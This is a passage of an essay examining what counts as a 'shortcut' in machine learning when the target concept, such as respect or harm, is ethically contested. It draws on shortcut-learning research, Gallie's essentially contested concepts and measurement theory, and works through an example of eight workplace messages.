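# What counts as a shortcut when the intended evaluative concept is contested

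## Shortcuts, intended solutions and contested concepts

In machine learning, a shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on familiar data but relies on something other than what the task was about. A network trained to recognise cows may respond to grass, because most photographs of cows also show grass, and then fail on a cow standing on a beach. Calling such a rule a shortcut means comparing it with the rule the network should have learned. This comparison is fairly easy for cows but difficult for concepts such as harm, honesty and respect, because people disagree about which cases count, give reasons for their disagreement, and have no agreed way of settling it. If someone says that a model uses a shortcut to sort messages into harmful and harmless, it is unclear which rule the model should have learned instead.

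Few authors have written on this exact problem. The researchers who defined shortcuts had photographs, X-rays and language tests in mind, while the philosophers who analysed contested concepts wrote about art, democracy and law, some of them decades before deep learning. Combining the two bodies of work means applying each to cases its authors did not discuss.

### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. The network could therefore sort the training pictures correctly by at least three features: shape, number of white pixels, or location. It did well on new pictures of the same kind, but its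 accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons were in other places, which showed that it had learned location.

A *decision rule*, in their terminology, is the relation between inputs and outputs that a model in fact implements. They arrange decision rules in four nested sets:

- All possible decision rules, including useless ones. A model that answers "star" whenever it detects a white pixel belongs here and nowhere further in, since every picture contains white pixels.
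- Rules that fit the training data. Some of these overfit, which means that they give right answers on the training pictures and wrong ones on new pictures from the same source.
- Rules that also pass a test on new pictures from the same source. The technical name for such a test is "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). Shape, pixel count and location all pass it.
- The *intended solution*, the decision rule that the people setting the task want the model to learn. Here that is classification by shape.

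A *shortcut* passes the i.i.d. test by using features that the intended solution does not use. More testing on similar data cannot expose it, because there it gives the same answers as the intended solution. Exposing it requires an *out-of-distribution test*, which uses data that differ from the training data in a way that makes the rival rules give different answers. For example, randomising the size of the objects makes a rule based on pixel counting fail, and moving them around does the same for a rule based on location. A *shortcut diagnosis* is the claim, backed by such a test, that a given model relies on a shortcut.

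Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", although people often have clear expectations. They add that intended solutions to complex problems are "mostly impossible to formalise", which is why people use machine learning. An engineer who cannot write down the rule for recognising a cat supplies pictures of cats instead. Yet they also require a good out-of-distribution test to have a well-defined intended solution. Testing a network on white noise after training it on photographs would not meet this requirement, because the data would be of a new kind but no answer would be right.

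The admissions and the requirement are compatible as long as people agree about cases. Everyone labels a picture of a star in the top left corner the same way without a complete definition of "star", so their agreement can replace a formal definition. But an out-of-distribution test consists of unusual cases by design, and for a concept like respect, those may well be the cases on which people disagree.

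### Shape and texture

The standard example of a shortcut diagnosis comes from an earlier paper, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The researchers made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, by repainting one image in the surface pattern of another. They showed the pictures to people and to four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the usual architecture for image recognition, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They measured shape bias as *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ), where *n*ₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and *n*ₜ the number that match the texture. People scored 95.9% and the network ResNet-50 scored 22.1%. The researchers then trained the same architecture on pictures whose textures they had replaced with those of randomly chosen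 paintings, and its score rose to 81%.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenged the earlier finding of a texture bias. They suppressed one kind of cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other, and concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape and that modern training much reduces this dependence.

Participants in the 2018 experiment were asked for the category they saw and told that there was no right or wrong answer. They were not told to go by shape, but nearly all of them did, which is why shape could serve as the benchmark. Burgert and colleagues point out that the set-up could have nudged participants towards shape, since they answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes. The human rule is also not always the one that people want. In the 2020 paper, Geirhos and colleagues note that in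 medicine, for instance, the aim may be to do better than human judgment. The intended solution can therefore differ from prevailing human practice, although the two coincide for cats.

### Relevant and spurious features

A more formal definition brings out what a diagnosis has to assume. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, start from a set of features *F*, which may be raw pixels or higher-level attributes such as the colour of a wing. A task is a mapping

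*T*: *F*_input → *F*_target

from input features to the features that the model has to predict. Some of the input features count as relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and these form the subset *F*_relevant ⊆ *F*_input. A correlation function *c* assigns each pair of features a number between 0 and 1. The correlation *c*(*fᵢ*, *fⱼ*) is *spurious* when *fⱼ* belongs to the target and *fᵢ* does not belong to *F*_relevant. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The strength of the correlation plays no part in the definition, and even a perfect correlation can be spurious.

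Their running example is a set of photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a network can score well by using the background. A network that does this misclassifies a landbird in front of a lake. This correlation exists in the world, but others arise only from how somebody collected the data, as when every photograph of a waterbird carries a photographer's signature and no photograph of a landbird does.

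Suppose now that the people setting the task want the model to classify by habitat. Then the background is relevant, and the correlation between the bird's own features and the label is spurious. A network trained earlier on the same photographs may still use the background exactly as before, but what was a shortcut under the old task is now the intended solution. Whether relying on texture is a shortcut can also depend on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite and aerial images rely on texture more than networks for everyday photographs do, and they suggest that texture-like patterns define many of the classes in those images, such as fields and residential areas. Anyone who calls that reliance a shortcut would need to identify what else distinguishes a field when seen from above.

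The definition therefore takes the set *F*_relevant as given. Steinmann and colleagues acknowledge that tasks in machine learning generally lack a precise definition, and that a model trained on birds receives only images and labels, with no account of what makes a bird a waterbird. Some methods for detecting shortcuts only show which features a model uses and leave an expert to judge whether those features are spurious. An ornithologist can do that for birds, but it is less obvious who the expert on respect would be.

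The literature on shortcuts comes closest to contested concepts when it discusses fairness. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool that Amazon built to predict strong candidates from their résumés. It had learned from earlier human decisions, in which gender was a strong predictor. Removing names did not help, because the tool inferred gender from clues such as the names of women's colleges. In one sense the tool reproduced its training data faithfully. Gender is a non-relevant feature here because of a judgment about what ought to count in hiring. Steinmann and colleagues also mention patterns that are real features of the world but that people may not want a model to reflect. The reasons for excluding these patterns differ from the reasons for excluding a lake in the background of a bird photo, though the technical treatment is much the same.

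### Evaluative concepts and annotators

"Strong candidate" is an *evaluative concept*, one whose use judges as well as describes, like harm, honesty and respect. Calling somebody courageous describes them as facing danger for the sake of something worthwhile, and also praises them. Philosophers call such concepts "thick", and they disagree about whether the description can be separated from the praise. Some think it can, so that somebody could in principle write a neutral description that picks out exactly the courageous acts. Others think a person has to grasp the point of the praise to know how the word applies to a new case. If they are right, an intended solution for an evaluative concept would be hard to write down for a reason that does not apply to a concept like "cat".

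In practice developers often give a model the concept by way of labels. An *annotator* is a person who labels examples for training or testing, for instance by marking a message as harmful or harmless. A common measure of how far several annotators agree is Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P* is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of annotators and *P*ₑ the rate to expect by chance. Full agreement gives 1, and agreement at chance level gives 0.

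In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures in pictures. On pictures from 2018 whose shapes and textures conflicted, agreement (kappa) was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. On pictures that the researchers had built with cleaner cues, it was 0.98 and 0.80. Many of the older pictures were hard to make out, and better pictures largely removed the disagreement, so the participants were not disagreeing about what an elephant's skin is. Annotators of harmful messages might produce the same kappa of 0.29 for a quite different reason.

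### Difficult, ambiguous, vague and contested

Some cases are merely difficult. Two doctors may read the same X-ray differently, but the patient either has pneumonia or does not, and further tests could show which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when nobody can tell whether a statement is true, that is usually relative to a particular method of settling the issue, and another method might do better.

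An ambiguous word has more than one meaning. Two people who disagree about whether a town has a bank may find that one means a river bank and the other a financial institution, which resolves the disagreement.

A vague word has borderline cases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a man who is 180 centimetres tall. There is no absolute answer to whether he should be called tall, and measuring him again would not provide one. Scholars draw the lines between vagueness and related categories in different places, and that encyclopedia classes vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity, but the differences between the categories matter for shortcuts.

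Difficult cases, ambiguity and vagueness do little to undermine a shortcut diagnosis. When a case is difficult, the labels contain errors, but the intended solution doesn't change. When a word is ambiguous, there are two tasks, and each can have its own intended solution. When a word is vague, people can know which feature matters even if they are unsure of the verdict. For example, a model that uses shoe size to judge whether men are tall takes a shortcut, wherever the cutoff for tallness should be.

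W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) defines such concepts as those "the proper use of which inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". Gallie illustrated the idea with two remarks about a painting. "This picture is painted in oils" may be wrong, because the painter used tempera, but people who argue about it agree on what the words mean and what evidence would settle the question. If they argue about "This picture is a work of art", they may disagree about how to use the term "work of art" in the first place. He held that such disputes are genuine and that each party has respectable arguments and evidence, although no argument resolves them.

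Gallie's model case is an imaginary championship in a game similar to skittles. The game has no points or referees, and the champions are the team that plays it best. One team relies on speed, another on direction, and others on swerve or spin. Each group of supporters calls its own team "the champions" and tries to win over the rest. They believe their team is the best at a game that all the teams are playing, so they are doing more than cheering.

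From this he drew a list of conditions. The concept must be appraisive, meaning it credits somebody with a valued achievement. The achievement must be internally complex, and people must be able to rank its parts in different orders of importance without absurdity. It must also be open, so that new circumstances can modify it in ways nobody can predict. Users must know that others contest their use of the concept, and must have some understanding of the criteria those others apply. Two further conditions distinguish a contested concept from a confused one. All users must acknowledge the authority of some original exemplar, such as an admired past team, and it must be plausible that their rivalry helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

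Democracy is one of his real examples. Some people take it to mean primarily the power of a majority to choose and remove governments. Others put first the equal chance of all citizens to reach political leadership, or their continuous participation in political life. A network might label countries as democratic or undemocratic by responding only to whether competing parties hold elections. Someone who stresses the power to remove governments will think the network has learned something close to the right rule, but someone who stresses participation will say it has learned a feature that often accompanies self-government, as grass often accompanies cows.

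The example also shows a limit of the formal definition. A feature is either in the set *F*_relevant or not, but Gallie's disputants mostly argue about how much weight each feature deserves. He observes that no one can bowl with speed alone, so every team must attach at least some importance to every factor. People could therefore agree on which features are relevant and still give opposite verdicts. Geirhos and colleagues sometimes use "shortcut" in a broader sense that does concern weight. They describe texture as an important attribute of an object, which the network wrongly equates with the whole definition. When a concept is contested, diagnosing a shortcut in this broader sense requires a judgment about how much weight each feature deserves, which is what the parties dispute.

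A word that every side claims may also be empty. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?*, examined the recount after the American presidential election of 2000, in which nearly all participants appealed to "the Rule of Law". Critics of the state official who certified the result thought she had undermined the rule of law, while her supporters thought she had exemplified it. The political theorist Judith Shklar had already suggested that the phrase had become meaningless through overuse. Waldron was sceptical of that diagnosis, which assumes that the phrase once had a clear meaning. In his account, people have nearly always contested the proper use of such terms. He later warned, in *The Rule of Law as an Essentially Contested Concept* (2021), against reading "essentially contested" as "very, very contested". The intensity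 of a dispute is therefore a poor sign of whether the concept is contested in Gallie's sense.

Philosophers after Gallie, among them H. L. A. Hart, John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin, separated the *concept* that the disputants share from the *conceptions* that divide them. A conception is one worked-out account of what the concept requires. Dworkin imagined a father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly. The father has some examples in mind, but he expects the children to apply the instruction to situations he never thought of, and he is ready to learn from them that something he had considered fair was unfair. He has asked them to follow the concept of fairness. Had he told them to decide every hard case by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, he would have laid down a conception. The people who set a task for a model face the same choice, and "the intended solution" refers to something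 different depending on what they choose. (Social scientists draw a neighbouring distinction between a construct, the unobservable thing they want to measure, and its operationalization, the procedure they use to measure it.)

Applying Gallie's account to harm and honesty takes some care. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and adherence to a religion, and he admitted that none of them meets his conditions perfectly. He set the central concepts of ethics apart because their everyday use appears to be uniform and universally acknowledged. Harm also fails his condition that a contested concept describe an achievement, though later writers have extended the idea to things that people condemn. A contested concept can also be ambiguous or vague, and Gallie remarked that such a concept is liable to be ambiguous at first and remains vague throughout. A less demanding notion is enough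 for asking about shortcuts, in which a *contested concept* is one that people share but whose proper application they dispute, with reasons and without an agreed way to settle it.

### What shortcut findings are evidence for

Researchers use shortcut diagnoses to draw conclusions about minds as well as to repair software. In the 2018 experiment, Geirhos and colleagues concluded from the gap between 95.9% and 22.1% that people and networks use "fundamentally different classification strategies". *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) likewise treats networks' preference for texture as a characteristic difference from human vision. It reports that networks whose training follows the course of human visual development approach the human level of shape bias.

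Geirhos and colleagues (2020) turn the inference into a general rule that nobody should credit a model with a high-level ability where shortcut learning adequately explains the result. They adapt the rule from Morgan's Canon, a maxim in comparative psychology that forbids explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process where a lower one will do. People readily assume that a system which performs like a human also works like one, and the paper warns against this with a story about rats. The rats seemed to find their way through a maze by telling subtle colours apart, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision, but they were actually smelling the paint. Under this rule, a shortcut diagnosis becomes a reason to deny that a network has the humanlike ability, or the humanlike concept, that its test scores suggested.

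The argument about cats compares the network's rule with the rule people use, finds that the two give different answers on unusual pictures, and concludes that the network lacks the human concept. This assumes that people roughly share a rule, and they did, since 95.9% of their answers followed shape. But people may not share a rule for a contested concept. A network may disagree with one group of annotators no more than another group of annotators does. Supporters of the fast bowlers and supporters of the straight bowlers disagree about who the champions are, but we don't infer that either group lacks the concept of a champion.

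## The view that disagreement leaves no shortcuts

A sceptic can turn Gallie's champions into an argument about machines: a model that applies the concept of respect by an unusual rule may simply have joined the dispute. The argument has three steps:

1. Whether a decision rule is a shortcut depends on which features the intended solution uses.
2. For a contested concept, people do not agree which features those are, and they have no agreed way to find out.
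3. A shortcut diagnosis for a contested concept is therefore undefined until somebody picks a conception. Once somebody has, it reports only that the model departs from that person's conception.

Machine learning research supports the claim about intended solutions, but it deals with shortcuts in general. The sceptic adds the conclusion about contested concepts.

Recent definitions still depend on an intention. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that act on camera images and verbal instructions, contrasts a shortcut policy with an "intended policy" and describes the misleading visual cue as irrelevant to the task. In training, instruction A always comes with cue A and instruction B with cue B. The test pairs each instruction with the other cue, and a robot that follows the cue instead of the instruction has taken a shortcut. The instruction determines what the robot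 should have done, which the training data alone could not do. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about their stars and moons example, in which a network cannot infer from the training pictures which of the successful rules people had in mind.

### Eight messages

Suppose a company wants a model to label workplace messages as disrespectful. A message may contain swearing, express contempt for the recipient, or disregard rank, as when a trainee corrects a director in front of the department. In the training data, every message that the annotators labelled disrespectful has all three features, and every other message has none. A model that responds to only one of the features, whichever it is, therefore scores 100% on this data.

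The company then builds an out-of-distribution test of eight messages, one for each combination of the three features. One is a polite note from the trainee, copied to everyone, pointing out that the director's figures are for the wrong year. It breaches rank but contains no swearing or contempt. The note is not disrespectful under conception A, which defines disrespect as contempt, but it is under conception B, which defines disrespect as contempt or a breach of rank. Four of the eight messages are disrespectful under A and six under B.

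Six of B's eight messages are disrespectful, so a model could score 75% on B by calling everything disrespectful. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of disrespectful messages the model classifies correctly and the share of the rest it classifies correctly. A model that guesses can expect 50%. The model that goes by rank catches four of the six disrespectful messages, or 67%, because only those four breach rank. It classifies both of the other messages correctly because neither breaches rank. Its balanced accuracy is the mean of 67% and 100%, which is 83%.

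| Rule the model uses | Balanced accuracy on A | Balanced accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing | 50% | 50% |
| Breach of rank | 50% | 83% |
| Contempt | 100% | 83% |
| Contempt or breach of rank | 75% | 100% |

To a supporter of A, the rank rule looks like a textbook shortcut. It was perfect in training and is no better than guessing now, just like the network that had learned where the stars were. A supporter of B sees a model that uses a relevant feature and overlooks another one, and that does exactly as well as the contempt rule. The model and its eight answers are the same in both cases, and only the answer key has changed. The keys differ on just two messages, the ones that breach rank without contempt, but those two are enough to move the rank rule from 50% to 83%. (The swearing rule fails on both keys, though the sceptic could imagine a third workplace that counts swearing as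 disrespectful in itself.)

So the test cannot be scored until someone picks a conception. Unlike white noise, which has no right answers, the eight messages have two sets of right answers, and nothing in the messages favours either set.

### Four standards for a bad correlation

Perhaps machine learning has a general standard for bad correlations that we could use to choose between the two keys. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined the standards researchers use. Their search for papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts returned 713 results. They first read 65 papers closely, most from a random sample of those results, and developed a set of categories. They then applied the categories to the remaining results, for a total of 287 relevant papers.

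In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Only 12 of the 287 papers (4%) used "spurious" that way. The others relied on one or more of four standards, which Bell and Wang call relevance (36% of papers), generalizability (44%), human-likeness (18%) and harmfulness (28%). Bell and Wang conclude that researchers judge a correlation by how it relates to their own expectations, and that it is rarely spurious because of the data alone.

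Relevance means that a model should use only correlations that are relevant to its task. Applying this standard requires specifying the task, and "find the disrespectful messages" contains the disputed word. Something similar already happens with reward models, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers and then use to score new answers for quality. Developers often treat an answer's length as a spurious cue. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two methods of removing the influence of length made reward models agree less with annotators overall. On prompts where annotators prefer the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. Somebody who values thoroughness could reasonably regard the correction as damage, although this doesn't prove that length itself is part of quality, since annotators may like the detail that longer answers can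 include.

Automating the search for shortcuts does not avoid the problem. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents a system that finds suspicious patterns in text without human annotation, and applies it to toxic comments among other things. A language model reads examples and proposes surface patterns that recur but are "not logically necessary for the classification task". Later stages test whether a classifier depends on a pattern by editing it out while keeping whatever determines the label. These stages give good evidence about what the classifier uses. But whether a pattern is unnecessary for toxicity depends on what toxicity is, and the system relies on the language model's judgment for that. In the workplace example, a tester who accepts A can edit out a breach of rank and keep the label, but a tester who accepts B cannot do this with the trainee's polite note.

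The system also has an optional filter that discards a pattern as "definitional" if it covers more than a set share of a class. Swearing, contempt and breach of rank each cover every disrespectful message in the company's training data, so the filter would discard all three if that share were set anywhere below 100%.

Generalizability requires that a correlation hold on data the model has not seen. Bell and Wang object that researchers rarely specify which data they mean. No correlation holds in every possible setting, so requiring complete generality would make every correlation spurious. For respect, choosing a setting partly means choosing a conception. The link between breaching rank and being disrespectful may hold well across army bases but fail in a start-up where everyone argues with the founder. Checking whether the link holds in a new setting also requires labels from that setting,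 and supporters of A and B would supply different ones.

A model meets the standard of human-likeness if it uses the correlations that a person would use for the same task. Even for vision, this standard assumes more than psychologists know. Bell and Wang cite evidence that most psychological research draws its participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that important findings about visual perception differed substantially elsewhere. The problem is clearer for the concept of respect. Supporters of A and supporters of B are both human, so the standard doesn't settle which correlations a model should use.

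The remaining standard is harmfulness. Many online comments that mention minority groups are abusive, and this correlation is real and stable. But an abuse detector that relies on it will also penalise innocent mentions, and one study cited by Bell and Wang found that such systems often rate neutral words like "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic. The correlation can therefore meet the standard of generalizability and fail that of harmfulness. An image generator that depicts nurses as women and chief executives as men presents a similar conflict, since most nurses are women and most heads of large American companies are men. Whether the generator is at fault depends on whether it should show the world as it is or as it might become. When the model has to learn the concept of harm itself, the standard is circular, because researchers must already know what is harmful to judge whether the model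 has learned the concept through a shortcut.

So we can't use any of the four standards to choose between A and B without first accepting A's answer or B's. But a survey of usage is limited evidence for the sceptic's view. It shows that researchers usually have their own expectations in mind when they call a correlation spurious, but they might do so even if a definition that didn't mention expectations were available.

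### Definitions that leave out intentions

The sceptic's first step is false if any definition of a shortcut works without an intended solution, and there are several candidates. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, note that the field has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature and review three approaches. These identify shortcuts by failure when the data change, by the lack of a causal link to the label, or by brittleness, meaning that small deliberate changes to the input stop the feature from being useful. A different approach compares how simple or easy to learn the features are.

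*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a precise version of the approach based on changing data. It splits an input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the target *y* that the core part lacks during training, but carries none during deployment. This definition does not refer to what anyone wants. It suits the paper's task of predicting how well an algorithm will perform on a given problem, because anyone can run the algorithm and measure *y*. Disrespect cannot be measured this way, so people must label the new messages. If supporters of A label them, rank carries no information beyond contempt, but if supporters of B do, it carries some. The definition also fails to pick out any feature in the company's data, because swearing, contempt and rank always coincide there and so none carries information that the others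 lack.

Under a causal definition, what counts as a shortcut also depends on the annotators. Bell and Wang describe a common view of causation, on which one variable causes another if changing the first changes the second. If a blunt but uncontemptuous correction is addressed to the director instead of a colleague, a supporter of B will label it differently, but a supporter of A will not. Rank is therefore a cause of the labels only when supporters of B assign them.

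The brittleness approach goes back to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, who studied tiny changes to pictures that fool a classifier. They treat a feature as a function *f* that assigns a number to each input *x*, with a label *y* of +1 or −1. The feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is at least some positive number ρ. It is robustly useful if

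E[ min *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) ] ≥ γ,

where E is the average over inputs, γ is another positive number, and the minimum runs over all changes δ in a set Δ(*x*) of permitted changes. In words, the feature still points to the right label after the worst permitted change.

Ilyas and colleagues showed in one experiment that brittle features can carry real information. They altered each training picture slightly, so that a standard classifier took it for something else, and gave it the matching wrong label. The pictures looked mislabelled to people, but a new classifier trained on them did well on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. The classifier was therefore not wrong to use these features, by the standard of predicting labels. Ilyas and colleagues call the vulnerability to such small changes a "human-centric phenomenon" because people specify which changes ought to make no difference.

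For photographs, the choice of Δ is uncontroversial, since nobody thinks an invisible change turns a cat into a dog. Some changes to messages, such as a typing error, are also uncontroversial. But supporters of A and B would disagree about redirecting a message from a colleague to the director, which leaves every word in place. A supporter of A would include this change in Δ and call a classifier brittle if its answer flipped, whereas a supporter of B would say the answer ought to flip. Anyone who wants to test for brittleness therefore has to decide first whether rank matters.

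Simplicity looks more promising, since how easily a network learns a feature is a fact about the network. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) proposes that simple solutions to complex problems are probably shortcuts. It uses a low-capacity network, which can learn little beyond simple rules, to set how much weight a larger network gives each training example. The proposal fits swearing well, because a list of words is enough to detect it, whereas recognising contempt takes some understanding of tone and context.

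Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, turned the idea into a measurement. They separate a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the training labels, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it. A shortcut feature is more available and less predictive than the core feature. They define shortcut bias as

bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier,

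where reliance is the extent to which decisions follow the shortcut feature over the core one. The optimal classifier is the one that makes the best statistical use of both. In artificial data where the core feature matched the label 90% of the time and the shortcut feature 85%, networks still over-relied on the shortcut feature if its signal was 64 times as strong. Linear models showed little of this bias, while adding a single nonlinear layer produced it and further depth increased it.

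This is a real finding about networks, and it doesn't depend on what anyone wanted. A network that relies on an 85% feature when a 90% feature is available predicts its own training labels less accurately than it could. But the measure treats those labels as correct. If supporters of B wrote them, a model that responds to rank and contempt is optimal, whatever supporters of A think of it. And in the company's data, all three features predict the labels perfectly, so every rule is optimal and there is no single optimal classifier to compare a model with.

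If we drop predictivity and call the easier feature the shortcut, which feature counts as the shortcut depends on the network. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from taking the location shortcut that their fully connected network took. The features that people call shortcuts are also not always the easier ones. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) tracked two shortcut labels early in training on photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. The network learned one faster than the true label and the other more slowly.

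Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain how the order can reverse. They model a network as choosing the rule *p* that minimises

*L*(*p*) + *N* · *D*(*p*),

where *L*(*p*) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D*(*p*) is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. With few examples the first term dominates and simple rules win. As the number of examples grows, the network can afford more complex rules that predict better. To test this, the researchers built a task in which a network had to say whether a handwritten digit was below or above five. The colour of the digit went with the answer in training and was simpler to use than its shape, which is the usual pattern for a shortcut. But the pictures also carried watermarks from sets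 of patterns that differed between sources of data. Using the watermarks meant memorising many patterns, and what the network memorised could fail on pictures from a new source. There the reliable rule was the simpler one, and too much training data could lead the network away from it.

Simplicity helps predict which rule a network will learn, but not whether that rule is right. For example, a strict regiment might count any failure to salute as disrespectful. A model that looked only for a salute would be using a very simple rule, and the regiment would be satisfied with it.

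Li and colleagues combine ease of learning with incorrectness. A shortcut, in their view, has to be easy to learn and also mislead. Their formal definition concentrates on misleading. They begin with a ground-truth function that gives every input its correct label, and a core feature is one that matches this function exactly. To see whether a model wrongly relies on feature α rather than feature β, they take pairs of inputs that differ in α and agree in β, and calculate

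*S*_α = (share of pairs to which the model gives the same answer) − (share of pairs whose correct labels are the same).

A negative value means the model separates inputs that belong together. *S*_β comes from pairs that differ in β and agree in α. Feature α is a shortcut relative to β if *S*_α < *S*_β, and the size of the bias is (*S*_β − *S*_α) / 2, which lies between 0 and 1 for a shortcut.

We can calculate the bias by hand from the eight messages, giving every eligible pair equal weight. For the model that uses only rank, let α be rank and β contempt. With A's labels as the ground truth, *S*_α is −1 and *S*_β is 1, so the bias is 1, the maximum. With B's labels, the values are −0.5 and 0.5, and the bias falls to 0.5. For the model that uses only contempt, A's labels make contempt the core feature, and Li and colleagues prove that a core feature can never be a shortcut relative to anything.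 With B's labels, contempt becomes a shortcut relative to rank, with a bias of 0.5. The calculation requires the correct labels, but no psychology or statement of intent. Li and colleagues assume that the task has a core feature, and the sceptic denies that people can agree on one for disrespect.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Depending on somebody's intention is not enough to make a diagnosis undefined, since shortcuts in object recognition depend on intention too, and it would be odd to deny that a network which misses a cow on a beach has taken one. Bell and Wang give the example of an ImageNet photograph labelled "tench", a kind of fish, which shows a person posing with a catch. The available labels include "sturgeon" and "scuba diver" but not "angler" or "person", so only the pixels that show the fish count as relevant. A different list of labels would have made the person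 relevant. Geirhos and colleagues likewise observe that networks generalise impressively in directions nobody wanted, for instance by identifying a guitar in an abstract pattern, and describe this as a failure to generalise "in the intended direction".

The sceptic can reply that the trouble comes from disagreement, because people who build a disrespect detector want different things from it, while people who build a cow detector all want the same thing. This is a better argument, but in making it the sceptic concedes that a diagnosis can depend on an intention and still be sound. The sceptic must also say how much agreement is enough. Complete agreement is too much to ask, since even in the experiment with shapes and textures about 4% of people's answers went by texture. If it is enough that those who set the task agree, then a company whose managers all accept B meets the requirement, however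 much the rest of the world disagrees. The sceptic would have to explain why disagreement outside the company matters for a disrespect detector when it would not matter for a fish detector.

The claim that a diagnosis "only reports the speaker's conception" is also weaker than it sounds, because the rank rule scores 50% on A no matter who runs the test. A supporter of B can get the same result and agree that the model has taken a shortcut relative to A. In the bird example of *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a shortcut is likewise relative to a chosen task.

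The sceptic has a stronger case against diagnoses that don't specify a conception of respect. If a company tests its model using A's labels and announces that it "takes shortcuts about respect", the company claims more than the test supports. The sceptic also has a stronger case against inferring from a shortcut that the model lacks the concept. Judged by B, the model that goes only by rank gets two of the eight messages wrong, because it overlooks contempt from people who are not breaching rank. A person who holds conception A also gets two wrong by B's standard. On verdicts alone, a supporter of B has no more reason to deny that the model has the concept of disrespect than to deny that the person has it.

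The sceptic's third step also does not follow from the second. People can disagree about a question that has a correct answer, so disagreement alone does not make a diagnosis undefined. The sceptic would have to show that no conception of respect is better than its rivals, which is a claim in moral philosophy that no test of a model can establish. The company could score its eight messages before that argument is settled by writing conception B into the staff handbook and using it as the answer key.

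## The view that a written definition is the standard

Writing conception B into the staff handbook is an example of a more general view. On this view, anyone testing for shortcuts on a contested concept should choose one conception, write it down in enough detail to decide difficult cases, and treat the document as the intended solution. A shortcut is then a rule that scores well on familiar cases by using features that have no role in the document. A model that departs from the document because it misreads a complicated clause is making an ordinary mistake, not taking a shortcut.

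On this view, the document can set the standard without being the best account of respect. A driver who thinks a limit of 50 kilometres per hour is too low for a road is still speeding at 60, and the police can establish this without settling what a safe speed would be. A good document also lists what does not count as disrespect. If the handbook excludes swearing at a broken printer, a tester can write pairs of messages that use the same swear word, aimed at a printer in one and at a colleague in the other, and see whether a model flags both. The exclusions help to specify which features are irrelevant, and the company's training labels could not do this.

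Most of the research that supports this view is about measurement and labelling. Shortcuts rarely come up in it, so applying it to them requires a further inference.

### Constructs and operationalizations

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply to computer systems the social scientist's distinction between a construct and its operationalization, the procedure used to measure it. Researchers can't observe a person's socioeconomic status, so they infer it from things like income, education and occupation. If they use income alone, they will underestimate the status of a wealthy artist with low earnings. We can see that the operationalization is at fault only if we keep it separate from the construct.

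Two questions then arise about any measurement. Reliability concerns whether similar inputs give similar results, including at different times. Validity concerns whether the results capture the construct. The difference is easiest to see with height, where the *n*th measurement is

*ĥ*ₙ = *h* + εₙ,

the true height *h* plus an error εₙ. If the errors are random and centred on zero, the average of many measurements approaches *h*. If the person wears thick-soled shoes every time, the measurements may agree to the millimetre and still all be too high.

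Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects:

- *Face validity*: the measurements look plausible.
- *Content validity*: the operationalization captures the whole construct and nothing else. Checking this includes asking whether the construct is contested, whether the procedure uses the right observable properties, and whether it combines them in the right way.
- *Convergent validity*: the measurements correlate with other measurements of the same construct that researchers have already validated.
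- *Discriminant validity*: the measurements correlate with measurements of other constructs only as far as the constructs themselves are related.
- *Predictive validity*: the measurements predict related properties that the procedure did not use.
- *Hypothesis validity*: the measurements support interesting hypotheses about the construct.
- *Consequential validity*: using the measurements has acceptable consequences.

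Discriminant validity comes closest to a test for shortcuts. If a disrespect detector's scores rise and fall exactly with the number of swear words, the detector lacks discriminant validity, unless disrespect is only swearing.

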